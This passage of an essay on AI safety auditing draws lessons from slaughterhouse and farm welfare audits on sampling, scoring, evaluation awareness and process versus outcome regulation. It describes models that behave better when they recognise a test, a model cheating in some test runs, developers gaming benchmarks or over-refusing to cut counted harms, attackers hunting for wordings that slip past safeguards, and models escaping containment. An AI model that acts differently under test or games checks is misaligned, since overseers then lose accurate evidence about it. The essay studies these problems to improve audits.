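The other feature is that the model itself may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently, even if everyone at the company is honest. This had no equivalent at Hallmark, where managers warned the workers, but the cattle knew nothing about audits and could not hide a limp to get a better score. A surprise test does not prevent evaluation awareness, because the test itself may contain clues, such as an implausibly neat scenario, characters with stock names, or a temptation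 to misbehave that is too obvious.

A model may behave better in a test without trying to deceive anyone, for example because it learned in training that such scenarios call for caution. A model that treats the scenario as fiction may instead take a harmful action because it believes nobody will be hurt, and the test then makes it look worse than it is.

Developers now report signs of evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. One common measure is how often the model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Suppose a model faces 1,000 scenarios and mentions a possible test in 200 of them. It misbehaves in one of those 200 (0.5%) and in 24 of the other 800 (3%). The overall rate is 2.5%, but if the model behaved better because it recognised the test, the rate in ordinary use could be 3% or more.

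That inference is uncertain in both directions. The 200 scenarios in which the model mentioned a test may have been the clumsiest ones and given it less reason to misbehave. The model may also have recognised some of the other 800 as tests without saying so, in which case the true rate in use would be higher than 3%.

An experiment is more informative than a count. Testers can present the same choice in more and less realistic settings and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also try to weaken its representation of "this is a test" and rerun the scenarios. If misbehaviour becomes more common, the original score was probably too favourable. If nothing changes, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the intervention reduced the model's awareness of being tested, which is hard to confirm.

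The number of times a model mentions being tested can become a target. If auditors marked a developer down for these mentions, the developer could train the model to stop making them. The score would improve, but the model would still be aware of being tested, and the auditors would have lost a warning sign.

### Training to the test

A developer can also raise a test score without making its model safer in use. The crudest way is to train the model on the test questions. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many tests are public. A developer may also write training examples in the style of a well-known test. The model may then refuse harmful requests in that style but comply with the same requests worded differently.

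Choosing between versions of a model has a similar effect, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer has ten versions that each fail on 3% of harmful requests, and tests each version on 1,000 such requests. The results vary by chance, and the best of the ten will typically show a failure rate of about 2.2%. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the score accurately reports the test result but understates the true failure rate by more than a quarter. A second test with new requests would, on average, give 3% again.

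An AI auditor can check whether a model has learned the test by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. If the model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult secret ones, it has probably learned the test. A slaughterhouse auditor doesn't need secret measures, because a plant that prepares for the audit practises stunning cattle with the first shot, which is the skill that matters.

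AI developers can also replace a harm that is audited with one that isn't, like the workers who beat cattle instead of using goads. If an auditor counts only harmful answers, a developer can reduce them by making the model refuse anything that sounds dangerous, including a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a drug. The remedy is to measure the likely substitute as well, which here is the share of harmless questions that the model refuses. Allowing no harmful answers at all would make this substitution more tempting, for the same reason that a ban on goads might lead to more beatings.

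### Checks drawn from real use

The AI counterpart of remote video auditing is to review a random sample of the model's work for real users. Reviewers would score ordinary conversations, or records of an AI agent's tasks, against the criteria used in the tests. Since the requests are real, there is no artificial scenario for the model to detect. The model might have information that any conversation could be reviewed, just as the workers know about the cameras, but it could not distinguish the ones that would be reviewed.

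Comparing the two sets of scores would also help validate the tests. If a model misreports its mistakes in 1% of test tasks but in 4% of similar real tasks, the auditor has direct evidence that the test result is too favourable. The tasks have to be similar because real users mostly ask for harmless things and give the model few opportunities to misbehave.

The slaughterhouses' experience suggests that an outsider should choose which conversations the auditor sees. A developer that chooses them has the same power as a plant manager who decides when to look at the footage. The auditor also needs a complete list of the places where the model runs, including inside the company, because a camera in the stunning area would not have recorded what workers did to cows in Hallmark's pens.

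Privacy is a greater obstacle in auditing AI conversations than in auditing a slaughterhouse. People tell AI models about their health, their finances and their employers' secrets, and many business customers do not allow outsiders to read their data. The developer could remove names and other personal details before review, but this may hide evidence of harm. It could also let an automated grader read the conversations and pass on only the scores, but the grader makes errors too.

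Review of real use also comes too late to inform a decision about whether to release a new model. A developer can partly address this by taking past conversations, with users' permission, and having the new model write the next reply. The requests look real because they came from real users. The method works less well for agents, because a new model may take a different step from the old one, and testers then have to invent how the website, the files or the other people would have responded. As the task continues, testers have to invent more of these responses, which gives the model more chances to detect that they aren't real.

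## Samples, pass marks and overall grades

An auditor sees only a sample of what happens, even when a measure is valid, auditors agree on it and the business behaves normally. Premise 5 is that an audit can observe enough to reach a verdict. Chance can put a business on the wrong side of a pass mark, and the rule that combines many results into one grade can hide the most important one.

### One hundred cattle and a 95% pass mark

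The slaughterhouse audits that Grandin designed require workers to stun at least 95% of cattle with the first shot. The auditor scores only 100 animals or one hour's production. The largest plants kill more than 250 cattle an hour, so they process 100 animals in less than half an hour, and a plant may have only one outside audit a year.

Suppose that in the long run a plant stuns a share s of its cattle with the first shot, and that each animal's result is independent of the others. The plant passes if no more than five of the 100 need a second shot. The binomial formula gives the probability:

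P(pass) = sum, for k = 0 to 5, of C(100, k) × (1 − s)^k × s^(100 − k)

Here k is the number of cattle that need a second shot, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k animals from 100. The table gives the results for one audit and for two ways of using four audits.

| True share stunned with the first shot | Passes one audit | Passes all four audits | Passes on the total of 400 cattle |
|---|---|---|---|
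| 90% | 6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 93% | 29% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 95% | 62% | 14% | 56% |
| 96% | 79% | 39% | 87% |
| 98% | 98% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

A plant at 93% falls short of the standard but passes a single audit 29% of the time, while a plant at 96% meets the standard but fails 21% of the time. A single audit is therefore good at separating a plant at 90% from one at 98%, but it often gives the wrong result for plants near the pass mark.

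How much repeated visits help depends on how the scheme combines their results. If a plant has to pass four audits in a row, the one at 93% has almost no chance of passing, but the one at 96% will fail 61% of the time. Applying the pass mark to all 400 cattle together makes both errors less likely than in a single audit. The plant at 93% then passes 7% of the time, and the one at 96% fails 13% of the time. At one audit a year, however, this takes four years, and by then the plant may have different workers and equipment.

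Real results probably vary more than the table suggests, because cattle killed in the same hour share a stunning gun and an operator. If the gun is worn, many shots fail together. Auditing 100 cattle on each of four days therefore gives better evidence than auditing 400 on one day.

A stricter limit would reduce one error but increase the other, and only more evidence reduces both. If the auditor allowed two failures in 100 instead of five, the plant at 93% would pass only 3% of the time, but the plant at 96% would fail 77% of the time.

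Very small samples are much worse. If a plant processes fewer than 25 animals an hour, an auditor who watches ten allows one mistake in total across stunning, falls, vocalisation and goad use. A plant that stunned only 90% of its cattle with the first shot, and made no other mistakes, would pass 74% of the time.

Another problem is that farm assessors often disagree about what they see. In *Implementing Welfare Quality® in UK assurance schemes*, Heath and her colleagues therefore doubt that a scheme can fairly pass or fail a single farm on its outcome scores. They suggest using a poor score as a reason to investigate further.

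### How Welfare Quality produces one class

The designers of the Welfare Quality protocol wanted to give each farm a single class, so they had to combine results as different as lameness, clean water and the mood of the herd. Czycholl, Büttner and colleagues (2015), in *Review of the assessment of animal welfare*, describe the three steps:

1. **Measures to criteria.** Formulas convert the measurements into scores for 12 criteria, such as "absence of disease", from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Going from no lame cows to 10% costs a farm far more points than going from 70% to 80%. Where a criterion combines results on different scales, the score depends on how many of them pass an alarm threshold.
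2. **Criteria to principles.** The criteria combine into scores for four principles, namely good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour.
3. **Principles to a class.** The four scores determine whether the farm is excellent, enhanced, acceptable or not classified.

The second step uses a Choquet integral, a kind of average that can give extra weight to the worst scores. The calculation starts with the lowest score and adds partial credit for each rise above it, depending on which criteria reach the higher level.

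Suppose a farm scores 30 for disease, 50 for injuries and 90 for painful procedures. Suppose also that the formula gives 40% credit for points that only injuries and painful procedures reach, and 10% for points that only painful procedures reach. (These credits are invented for the example.) The health score is then:

30 + 0.4 × (50 − 30) + 0.1 × (90 − 50) = 42

The ordinary average would be 57. Ten more points for painful procedures would raise the health score by one point, while ten more for disease would raise it by six, so the farmer gains most by improving the lowest-scoring criterion.

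The third step is more lenient.

| Class | Every principle above | In addition |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 55 | Two principles above 80 |
| Enhanced | 20 | Two principles above 55 |
| Acceptable | 10 | Three principles above 20 |

The designers originally required a farm to reach the threshold for its class (20, 55 or 80) on all four principles. They relaxed this rule because no farm in a trial was rated excellent. A farm can now be "acceptable" with one principle below 20, the score that was supposed to represent compliance with the law.

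### Missing data and hidden disease on 92 farms

In a study by Heath and colleagues, professional assessors used this system on 92 dairy farms in England and Wales. The researchers could calculate an overall class for only 7% of the farms (about six). A single missing value makes it impossible to calculate a criterion, the principle it belongs to and the overall class.

Complete data are hard to get when a protocol has so many measures. This one has 67, of which 58 applied to British farms. If assessors had recorded each of the 58 on 99% of farms, with the gaps at random, 44% of farms would still have lacked at least one measure and so had no class.

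The actual gaps were much larger. About a quarter of the behavioural observations, which take two and a half hours per farm, were missing. The largest gap was for the question of whether farmers used painkillers when removing horns, which had no answer for 67 farms. Without that answer, a farm could not be scored on painful procedures, and so could not be scored on good health. A mainly outcome-based protocol therefore could not reach a verdict because a process measure was missing. Nobody followed up incomplete assessments, so a scheme with closer supervision would probably have fewer gaps.

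Some of the classes the researchers could calculate were hard to defend. One farm classed as "enhanced" had a mastitis rate of 89%, while the median in the study was about 12%. On one farm classed as "acceptable", 30% of the cows were severely lame.

Heath and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if every farm had matched the best farm in the study on one problem at a time. Reducing mastitis to the best level moved no farm into a higher band for good health, nor did doing the same for any other single disease. Removing lameness moved 20% of farms up a band. Only about ten farms had a health score, and the broad bands could hide small rises. Reducing mastitis probably moved no farm up because it was only one of many items within the disease criterion. The Choquet integral gives extra weight to a low criterion, but the first step had already diluted the effect of mastitis on that criterion.

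Better water troughs had a much larger effect. Bringing every farm's troughs up to the best level raised the share of farms in the top band for good feeding from 26% to 59%. A farmer who wanted a better score might therefore have bought troughs before tackling mastitis.

The same pattern appeared in a separate analysis, reported by Collins, Burn and colleagues (2021) in *Time-Consuming, but Necessary*. The thirst criterion predicted a dairy farm's overall class better than any other part of the protocol, which they attribute to an unintended effect of the scoring, not to the importance of water. For broiler chickens, the class depended heavily on drinker space and stocking density and barely responded to changes in the outcome measures. The designers had chosen animal-based measures wherever they could, but the formula gave a few process measures most of the influence over the class.

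### Audits in which every measure must pass

Grandin's audit has no total score. A plant has to meet all five limits, so a good result on falls cannot make up for a bad one on stunning. No score can make up for an act of abuse either, and the auditor can fail a plant for abuse that is not on the standard's list.

This rule would have prevented a farm with 89% mastitis from getting a good result, provided that mastitis was one of the measures. But false failures become more likely as measures are added. A plant with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent measures has only a 59% chance of passing them all. Partial improvement also doesn't count towards the verdict. A plant that goes from 60% to 94% on stunning still fails, even though it has spared many animals a second shot.

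An all-must-pass rule therefore works best with a short list, which leaves some things out. Grandin acknowledges that some welfare specialists may consider five measures incomplete. She defends the choice on cost, since the same auditor can check food safety on the same visit. By comparison, the assessors in the Welfare Quality study said each farm took at least five hours.

### Whether a few indicators can stand for many

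Assessors could use a shorter list of measures and lose little information if the measures they kept nearly always rose and fell with the ones they dropped. Collins and colleagues tested for this on 51 English dairy farms. One assessor recorded 96 outcome measures, which took 12 to 14 hours per farm over two days. The share of lame cows was correlated with 33 other measures, the most of any measure, but most correlations in the study were weak or moderate.

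The researchers also looked for "iceberg indicators", single measures that reflect the general state of a herd. To summarise that state, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that captures the most variation between farms. The best combination captured only 16.9%, so no single weighted score could represent most of the differences between these herds.

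The best predictors of this combined score were the share of lame cows and the assessor's ratings of how calm and happy the herd seemed. Even these predicted the correct quarter of the ranking for only about half the farms, compared with a quarter of farms by guessing. Collins and colleagues conclude that an assessor still needs many different measures for a detailed picture of welfare.

A few indicators may be enough to decide which farms to visit. Collins and colleagues cite studies in which a handful of figures from national databases, mostly on deaths, fertility and udder health, predicted the results of full assessments at least moderately well.

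An iceberg indicator for AI safety seems even less likely, because benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models differently. An auditor could use one quick test to choose which models to examine first, but not to rule out hazards that the test does not cover.

### Letter grades for AI companies

The closest AI equivalent to a Welfare Quality class is the overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades with equal weight.

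The six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Only the current harms domain mainly measures outcomes. It covers results on safety benchmarks, how well safeguards resist attack, and known incidents, along with some policies such as those on military use. The other domains mostly record what a company has written, done or disclosed. Outcome measures therefore determine about a sixth of the overall score.

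With a plain average, a strong grade for governance can fully offset a weak one for current harms. A company with an A (4.0) for governance, an F (0) for current harms and a C (2.0) in the other four domains scores 2.0, the same as a company with a C in every domain.

In the published grades, for example, Meta received a D- for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, each received a C-. Meta still had a higher overall score, 1.32 against their 0.88 and 0.87, because it had higher grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first with 2.66. If its B- for current harms had been an F, it would still have scored about 2.2 and finished second, behind OpenAI.

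Letter grades add another problem, because a tiny change in score can change the grade. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28 in the next edition, and its grade fell from C+ to C, although one passage of the 2026 report still gives it a C+. If five reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer marking OpenAI a full letter lower in one domain could account for the whole drop. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

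The index also handles missing evidence differently from Welfare Quality. Four of the nine companies did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey but still received grades. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The scores for companies' White House pledges have the same problem. An auditor could avoid it by reporting "not enough evidence" as a separate result.

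Fixed weights would make the calculation clearer, but a strength in one area could still hide a weakness in another. The Cloud Security Alliance describes new weights for RiskRubric, a risk score for AI services, which give 20% to security and 16% each to transparency, reliability, privacy, safety and "excessive agency". If the score were a plain weighted sum, a service with no marks for safety and full marks for everything else would get 84 out of 100. The actual score also includes an adjustment for the type of service, which might change this result.

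These averages are a reasonable way to compare how much effort companies make across many areas, but a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

### A single verdict on a model

Governments have begun to influence release decisions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

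A yes-or-no decision needs a rule for combining the evidence, and outsiders can check that rule only if it is published. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, so outsiders cannot read it to find out whether a good result on one hazard can offset a bad result on another.

A pass mark for a model has the same sampling problem as one for a slaughterhouse. Suppose a safeguard passes an audit if it fails on at most 1% of 1,000 harmful requests. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1.5% would pass about 12% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.8% would fail the audit about 18% of the time. With 10,000 requests, the first would almost never pass and the second would fail the audit only about 1% of the time.

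An auditor can send an AI system 10,000 requests far more easily than watch 10,000 cattle, but the requests have to be different enough to count as separate evidence. If all 10,000 are rewordings of 20 basic attacks, the result depends mostly on how the safeguard handles those 20, much as the result for 100 cattle may depend on one stunning gun.

### When a strength can make up for a weakness

A good result for one part of a system should offset a bad result for another only if the first part stops the harm that the second lets through. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and a separate filter blocks 90% of the resulting answers. Only 0.5% of the requests then succeed, so the filter makes up for the model's weakness. The auditor should measure this combined rate by attacking the model and filter together, because the attacks that get past the model may also be the most likely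 to get past the filter.

Governance does not make up for a weak safeguard in this way. A good whistleblowing policy cannot block an answer about nerve agents. It may help the company find and repair the weakness, but then a later test should show a lower failure rate. Until it does, the auditor has no reason to rate the safeguard higher because of the policy.

Strong protection against chemical misuse does not make up for weak protection against a biological attack. For claims about severe harm, an audit should therefore follow Grandin's approach and set a limit for each hazard, without a total score that can hide a failure.

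Auditors can make process evidence a condition of passing instead of awarding extra points for it. If the auditor cannot confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, even a very low failure rate does not support a claim about the product. Some findings, such as falsified test logs or a model deliberately concealed from the auditor, could mean automatic failure, as acts of abuse do in a slaughterhouse audit.

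To reduce false failures, an audit should have few limits, and the auditor should collect more evidence when a result is close to a limit. Less serious matters, such as how clearly a company writes its documentation, can go into an average or a separate report.

Publishing each result also lets readers judge the hazards that concern them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, does this in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the tracker lists a 5.7% chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse, and a 6.2% chance for biological misuse. It also reports that the model cheated in 8.0% of test runs on ordinary tasks. A firm that wants an AI agent to do its bookkeeping can look at the last figure, which an overall grade would combine with the other two.

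One objection to an all-must-pass rule is that every developer might fail. If that happens, the auditor should report it and keep the limit, because the acceptable failure rate for a safeguard against a severe harm depends on how bad the harm would be, not on what the best company has achieved. The designers of Welfare Quality faced this problem with their top class and relaxed the requirements, which was reasonable for a system meant to rank farms and encourage improvement.

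## Rare catastrophic harm and the case for checking procedures

Lameness is so common in dairy herds that an assessor who scores 20 cows will almost certainly see a lame one. The worst harms from AI, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build, are rare or have never happened. An auditor who looks for them may count zero whether the developer's safeguards are strong or weak. Premise 5, that an audit can observe enough to reach a verdict, is therefore much harder to accept for these harms.

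### What a clean record supports

Suppose an auditor runs n independent trials, each with the same probability p of failure, and sees no failures. The probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, the auditor sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the upper limit is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a run of 300 clean trials would still happen about one time in 20.

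Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They state it for samples of more than 30. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate when the sample is large.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures this would mean in a million similar attempts |
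|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The same formula applies to years without a catastrophe. Taken alone, three such years are compatible with a yearly probability of catastrophe of up to 63%, and supporting a figure below 1% would take about 300. People usually have background knowledge beyond this record, and statisticians can combine it with the results of the trials. An engineer who has examined how a company built and maintains its safeguards may have good reason to expect a much lower failure rate. But that reason is largely process evidence, and it may justify more confidence than the trials can.

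### When an attacker chooses the trials

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that failure is as likely in each trial as in the uses the auditor cares about. These assumptions are reasonable for accidents in ordinary use if the auditor samples real tasks at random, but not for misuse, because attackers look for the requests that work.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a harmful request, and a safeguard always blocks 999 of them but always fails against the other one. An auditor who picks a wording at random 300 times has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. The bound of 1% on the average failure rate is then correct, since the actual average is 0.1%. But an attacker who tries all 1,000 wordings is certain to find the one that works, and can then reuse it or post it online, where it will work every time for anyone who copies it.

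For deliberate misuse, counting attackers makes more sense than counting requests. If ten skilled teams work separately for two weeks each and all fail, the auditor has ten trials without a successful attack. By the exact formula, these trials support the claim that fewer than about 26% of such teams would succeed, provided that real attackers are no more skilled or persistent. This claim is weak, but it is closer to what people want to know than the share of requests that a model refused.

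### When to regulate by procedure

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, set out when a regulator should check how firms manage a hazard instead of the results. They divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output. Performance-based rules, the only type that calls for outcome measures, apply to output and limit the result, such as the amount of pollution. Technology-based rules apply to acting and require particular equipment or steps. Management-based rules apply to planning and require each firm to analyse its own hazards, write procedures to control them and, usually, follow those procedures.

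The best kind of rule depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure results and how much firms differ from one another and change over time.

| | Similar, stable firms | Varied or changing firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Limit the result or require particular equipment | Limit the result |
| **Results costly to measure** | Require particular equipment | Require planning and management |

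Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in the bottom right of this table because AI tools vary widely in design and use, and change quickly. A uniform performance test can cover a car's AI-assisted brakes along with any other brakes, but it can't cover a general-purpose model, whose possible harms are too numerous and too hard to define. They would therefore require developers to look for possible harms, test for them and monitor their models after release. They would add specific rules where the right response is clear, such as requiring a model to give a crisis line to a user who asks about self-harm.

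Catastrophic harm is especially hard to regulate by results. A firm would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk of a major accident because such accidents are complex and rare, according to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017). The article describes a study on regulating industries such as pipelines and offshore oil, conducted by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science.

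The study considers two ways to use outcomes despite this difficulty. One is to count near misses. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* recommends tracking them to see whether safety rules are working, but warns that they may be too loosely related to major accidents to serve as an enforceable limit. The nearest AI equivalent is a model that breaks out of a test environment without doing serious damage. The other way is to penalise a firm after an accident, which the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* groups with general duties to keep a workplace safe. Liability gives firms a reason to be careful, but an auditor cannot use it to judge a model before release, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

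These works do not give the theory independent support, because Coglianese co-wrote the two papers and the article and sat on the National Academies' committee. The committee itself said that systematic research was lacking on which kinds of rule work and under what conditions.

The case for checking procedures also depends on what counts as an outcome. Coglianese and Lazer let the regulator measure a substitute for the harm if the two are closely correlated. Nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented, but an auditor can easily count how often it fails in a test. If test failures predicted real misuse well, AI would belong in the top row of the table and a regulator could set a limit on failures. An auditor therefore needs to rely less on procedure for hazards that have more valid tests.

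Management-based rules can also give firms a reason to avoid looking for hazards. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it before costs. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a $2 million safety measure that the regulator would force the firm to adopt, planning is worth minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. An AI developer may similarly hesitate to investigate an ability that would oblige it to delay a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write, which gives them a reason to write undemanding ones. An auditor therefore has to judge how thoroughly the company looked for hazards, as well as whether staff follow the plan.

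### Hazard control points in food safety

Grandin modelled her slaughterhouse audits on a food safety system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which is also one of Coglianese and Lazer's main examples of management-based regulation. Under HACCP, a food company has to:

1. draw a flow chart of production and list the hazards at each stage
2. identify the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level
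3. set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature
4. decide how staff will check the limit, and how often
5. plan the response to a breach, which includes finding the cause, preventing a repeat and keeping unsafe food off the market
6. keep records and check whether the plan works.

Cooking temperature is a process measure strongly linked to the outcome, because enough heat kills the bacteria. This link makes such control points useful against rare harm, since an inspector can check the oven every day even if no customer has fallen ill for years.

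USDA uses HACCP but also tests meat against limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. It does not rely on these tests alone because they cover only a few samples, and some meat has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive.

HACCP's early results were mixed. In 2000 and 2001, USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, 42 of them because of incomplete hazard analyses. Yet *Salmonella* was between 10% and 60% less common than before HACCP, depending on the type of meat, and the combined rate of illness from seven food-borne bacteria fell 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer point out that these comparisons do not control for other causes, but if HACCP did cause the improvement, even incomplete plans were worth having.

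Inspectors also had trouble judging the plans. USDA had staff in every meat plant, but they could assess only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review every plan. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates seafood, inspected fish processors once a year. In about half the inspections, the production line the inspector had chosen was not running, so the inspector could review only the paperwork.

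An AI auditor could similarly concentrate on the few points where a failure would allow harm. In a test that requires containing a model, these might be the network connection, the model's access rights and the shutdown system. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that occasional visits may be enough to check costly equipment, while routine behaviour may need almost constant observation because firms may behave well only when the inspector is there. An auditor could therefore confirm the network's design in a visit or two, but would need continuous logs to know whether staff had given a model extra access between visits.

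HACCP only works against hazards that somebody has foreseen. Food scientists have studied *Salmonella* for more than a century, but AI developers may not know all the steps by which a new model could cause harm. Control points should therefore supplement open-ended testing, in which testers look for failures missing from the flow chart.

### The risk of box-ticking

Critics of process rules expect companies to comply on paper without becoming safer, an objection that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes to the EU's AI Act. Compliance with detailed governance rules tends to become box-ticking, and whether that makes AI safer depends on how well the regulator predicted which procedures would prevent harm. A requirement that suits credit scoring may be entirely wrong for moderating social media posts.

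This objection applies most strongly to fixed lists of procedures. Management-based rules partly avoid it because each company must work out which procedures it needs, but they have a similar weakness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees, reviews and documents that satisfy the regulator but don't change its practices or risks. The review recommends fewer reporting requirements and more accountability for the people who make decisions.

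Attitudes inside companies may contribute to the problem. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), practitioners sorted regulatory requirements by effort and impact. They rated logging, performance monitoring and human oversight as high-impact, but considered technical documentation and formal risk management a lot of work for little effect. They tended to treat a requirement superficially if they thought it served outside checkers more than it improved the system.

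Such ratings are opinions and do not show which requirements reduce harm. Staff may undervalue a document because it helps outsiders find their mistakes. Still, an auditor can reduce box-ticking by asking for records that staff already rely on, such as test logs and alerts, instead of documents written for the audit. The auditor can also look for decisions that a procedure changed. If a company's risk reviewers have approved 30 releases in a row without requesting any changes, the review may be a formality.

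Supporters of management-based rules accept that box-ticking is a danger. Coglianese and Crum write that without continuing oversight, firms may just "go through the motions", and conclude that regulators or other outsiders have to audit them.

### Where the farm comparison breaks down

Farm audits differ from AI safety audits in at least five ways that affect the choice of measures.

A farm scheme with thousands of members can check whether farms that follow a procedure have fewer lame cows. There are too few frontier AI developers for a similar comparison to show whether a safety team or a board committee prevents failures. But testers can collect thousands of results from a single model. The small number of developers is therefore a reason to prefer outcome measures, at least for failures that show up in tests.

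AI models change within months, while a cowshed may stay the same for decades, so a model's test result may not apply to its next version. A procedure for deciding which changes require a new test can remain useful through many versions. This favours process measures, although less so where the auditor can repeat the tests automatically at little cost.

AI auditors also have no settled standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) reported that the lack of technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities made results from different assessors difficult to compare. This is a problem for outcome measures, but the lack of agreement about procedures is probably worse, because two auditors who disagree about the best way to contain a model can still agree that it escaped. On balance, the lack of standards favours outcome measures.

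A model may recognise that it is being tested, whereas a cow does not know that an assessor is scoring her. This evaluation awareness is a reason to prefer process measures for claims about how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, particularly controls that work whatever the model does, such as blocking internet access. It is less of a problem for tests of misuse, because an auditor can send the same request that a criminal would.

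Finally, harm from AI mostly happens away from the company's premises. A farm assessor can find an injured cow in the barn, but investigators may never learn that an attacker used an AI model, or which one. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar problem with food, where contamination is so hard to trace to a particular plant that the plant has too little incentive to prevent it. This difficulty favours process measures over counts of harm, but not over tests of the model before release.

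### Which measures suit which claims

These differences do not all support the same type of measure, so an auditor has to choose measures for each claim separately. The auditor can base the choice on how often the failure occurs, whether testers can provoke it safely and whether anyone can reverse the damage.

In an audit, a failure is rare when the auditor cannot observe enough ordinary use to check whether its rate is within the acceptable limit. By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 3/p trials without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is no higher than p. A limit of one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials, which is feasible for many AI tests, but a limit of one in 10 million needs about 30 million.

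| Failure in ordinary use | Safe to provoke in a test? | Reversible? | What to audit | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Either | Yes | Outcomes in use | The model seldom refuses harmless questions |
| Common | Yes | No | Outcomes in tests before release, then in use | The agent does not delete customers' only copies of files |
| Rare | Yes | Yes | Outcomes in tests, with a process check that the test matches the product | The agent does not send payments that the bank would have to recall |
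| Rare | Yes | No | Both, and each has to pass | Safeguards stop dangerous biological misuse |
| Rare | No | Either | Process, with tests of individual controls | A highly capable internal model cannot take over the company's servers |

Auditors can learn from failures in use when the company can reverse the damage, but they need evidence before release when the damage would be irreversible. At that stage, process checks can help protect against unusual attacks that outcome tests may miss, and outcome tests can help reveal whether a well-designed procedure fails in practice.

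For the case in the last row, nobody should test the outcome by releasing a dangerous model onto live systems. The auditor can still test parts of the protection, for example by checking that the shutdown system works or that an ordinary program with the model's access rights cannot reach other servers. For irreversible harm, the auditor should also demand barriers directly linked to the outcome rather than rely on written policies. If there are none, the auditor should report that the evidence cannot support the claim.

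To apply the rule, an auditor must judge which failures testers can provoke. An auditor who suspects that the model recognises the tests should treat the failure as one that testers cannot provoke, and rely more on controls.

### A worked audit: safeguards against biological misuse

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop people from using its model to help build a biological weapon. No audit could show that every attacker will fail, so the auditor first narrows this to a testable claim that, on a given date, nobody with an ordinary account can get substantial help with a biological weapon beyond what is easily available elsewhere. The auditor needs to check the developer's procedures because failure should be rare and the harm would be irreversible. The auditor also needs test results, which can be gathered safely because testers only have to obtain an answer from the model and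 have specialists judge it under tight security.

The audit begins by examining what the model can do with its safeguards off. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, so specialists have to check what the developer's tests measure. If they are confident that the model could not substantially help someone make a weapon even without safeguards, the rest of the audit can be much shorter. The steps below assume that the model could provide such help.

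The process items establish that the safeguards cover the whole service and that the test results apply to it.

| Process item | Evidence | Finding that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Every route to the model | The company's list of products and versions, compared with server records | A customer can reach the model without the safeguards |
| Hazard analysis | The company's written account of how people might seek help, which the auditor's specialists review | It omits a serious and plausible route |
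| Match between test and product | Versions and settings of both systems | They differ in a way that affects the safeguards |
| Response to alerts | 100 serious alerts that the auditor chooses at random | Staff left any of them unexamined for more than a day |
| Protection of the model weights | Access records and a penetration test | The testers could have copied the weights |

The outcome items measure how well the safeguards work. The sample sizes and limits here are illustrative.

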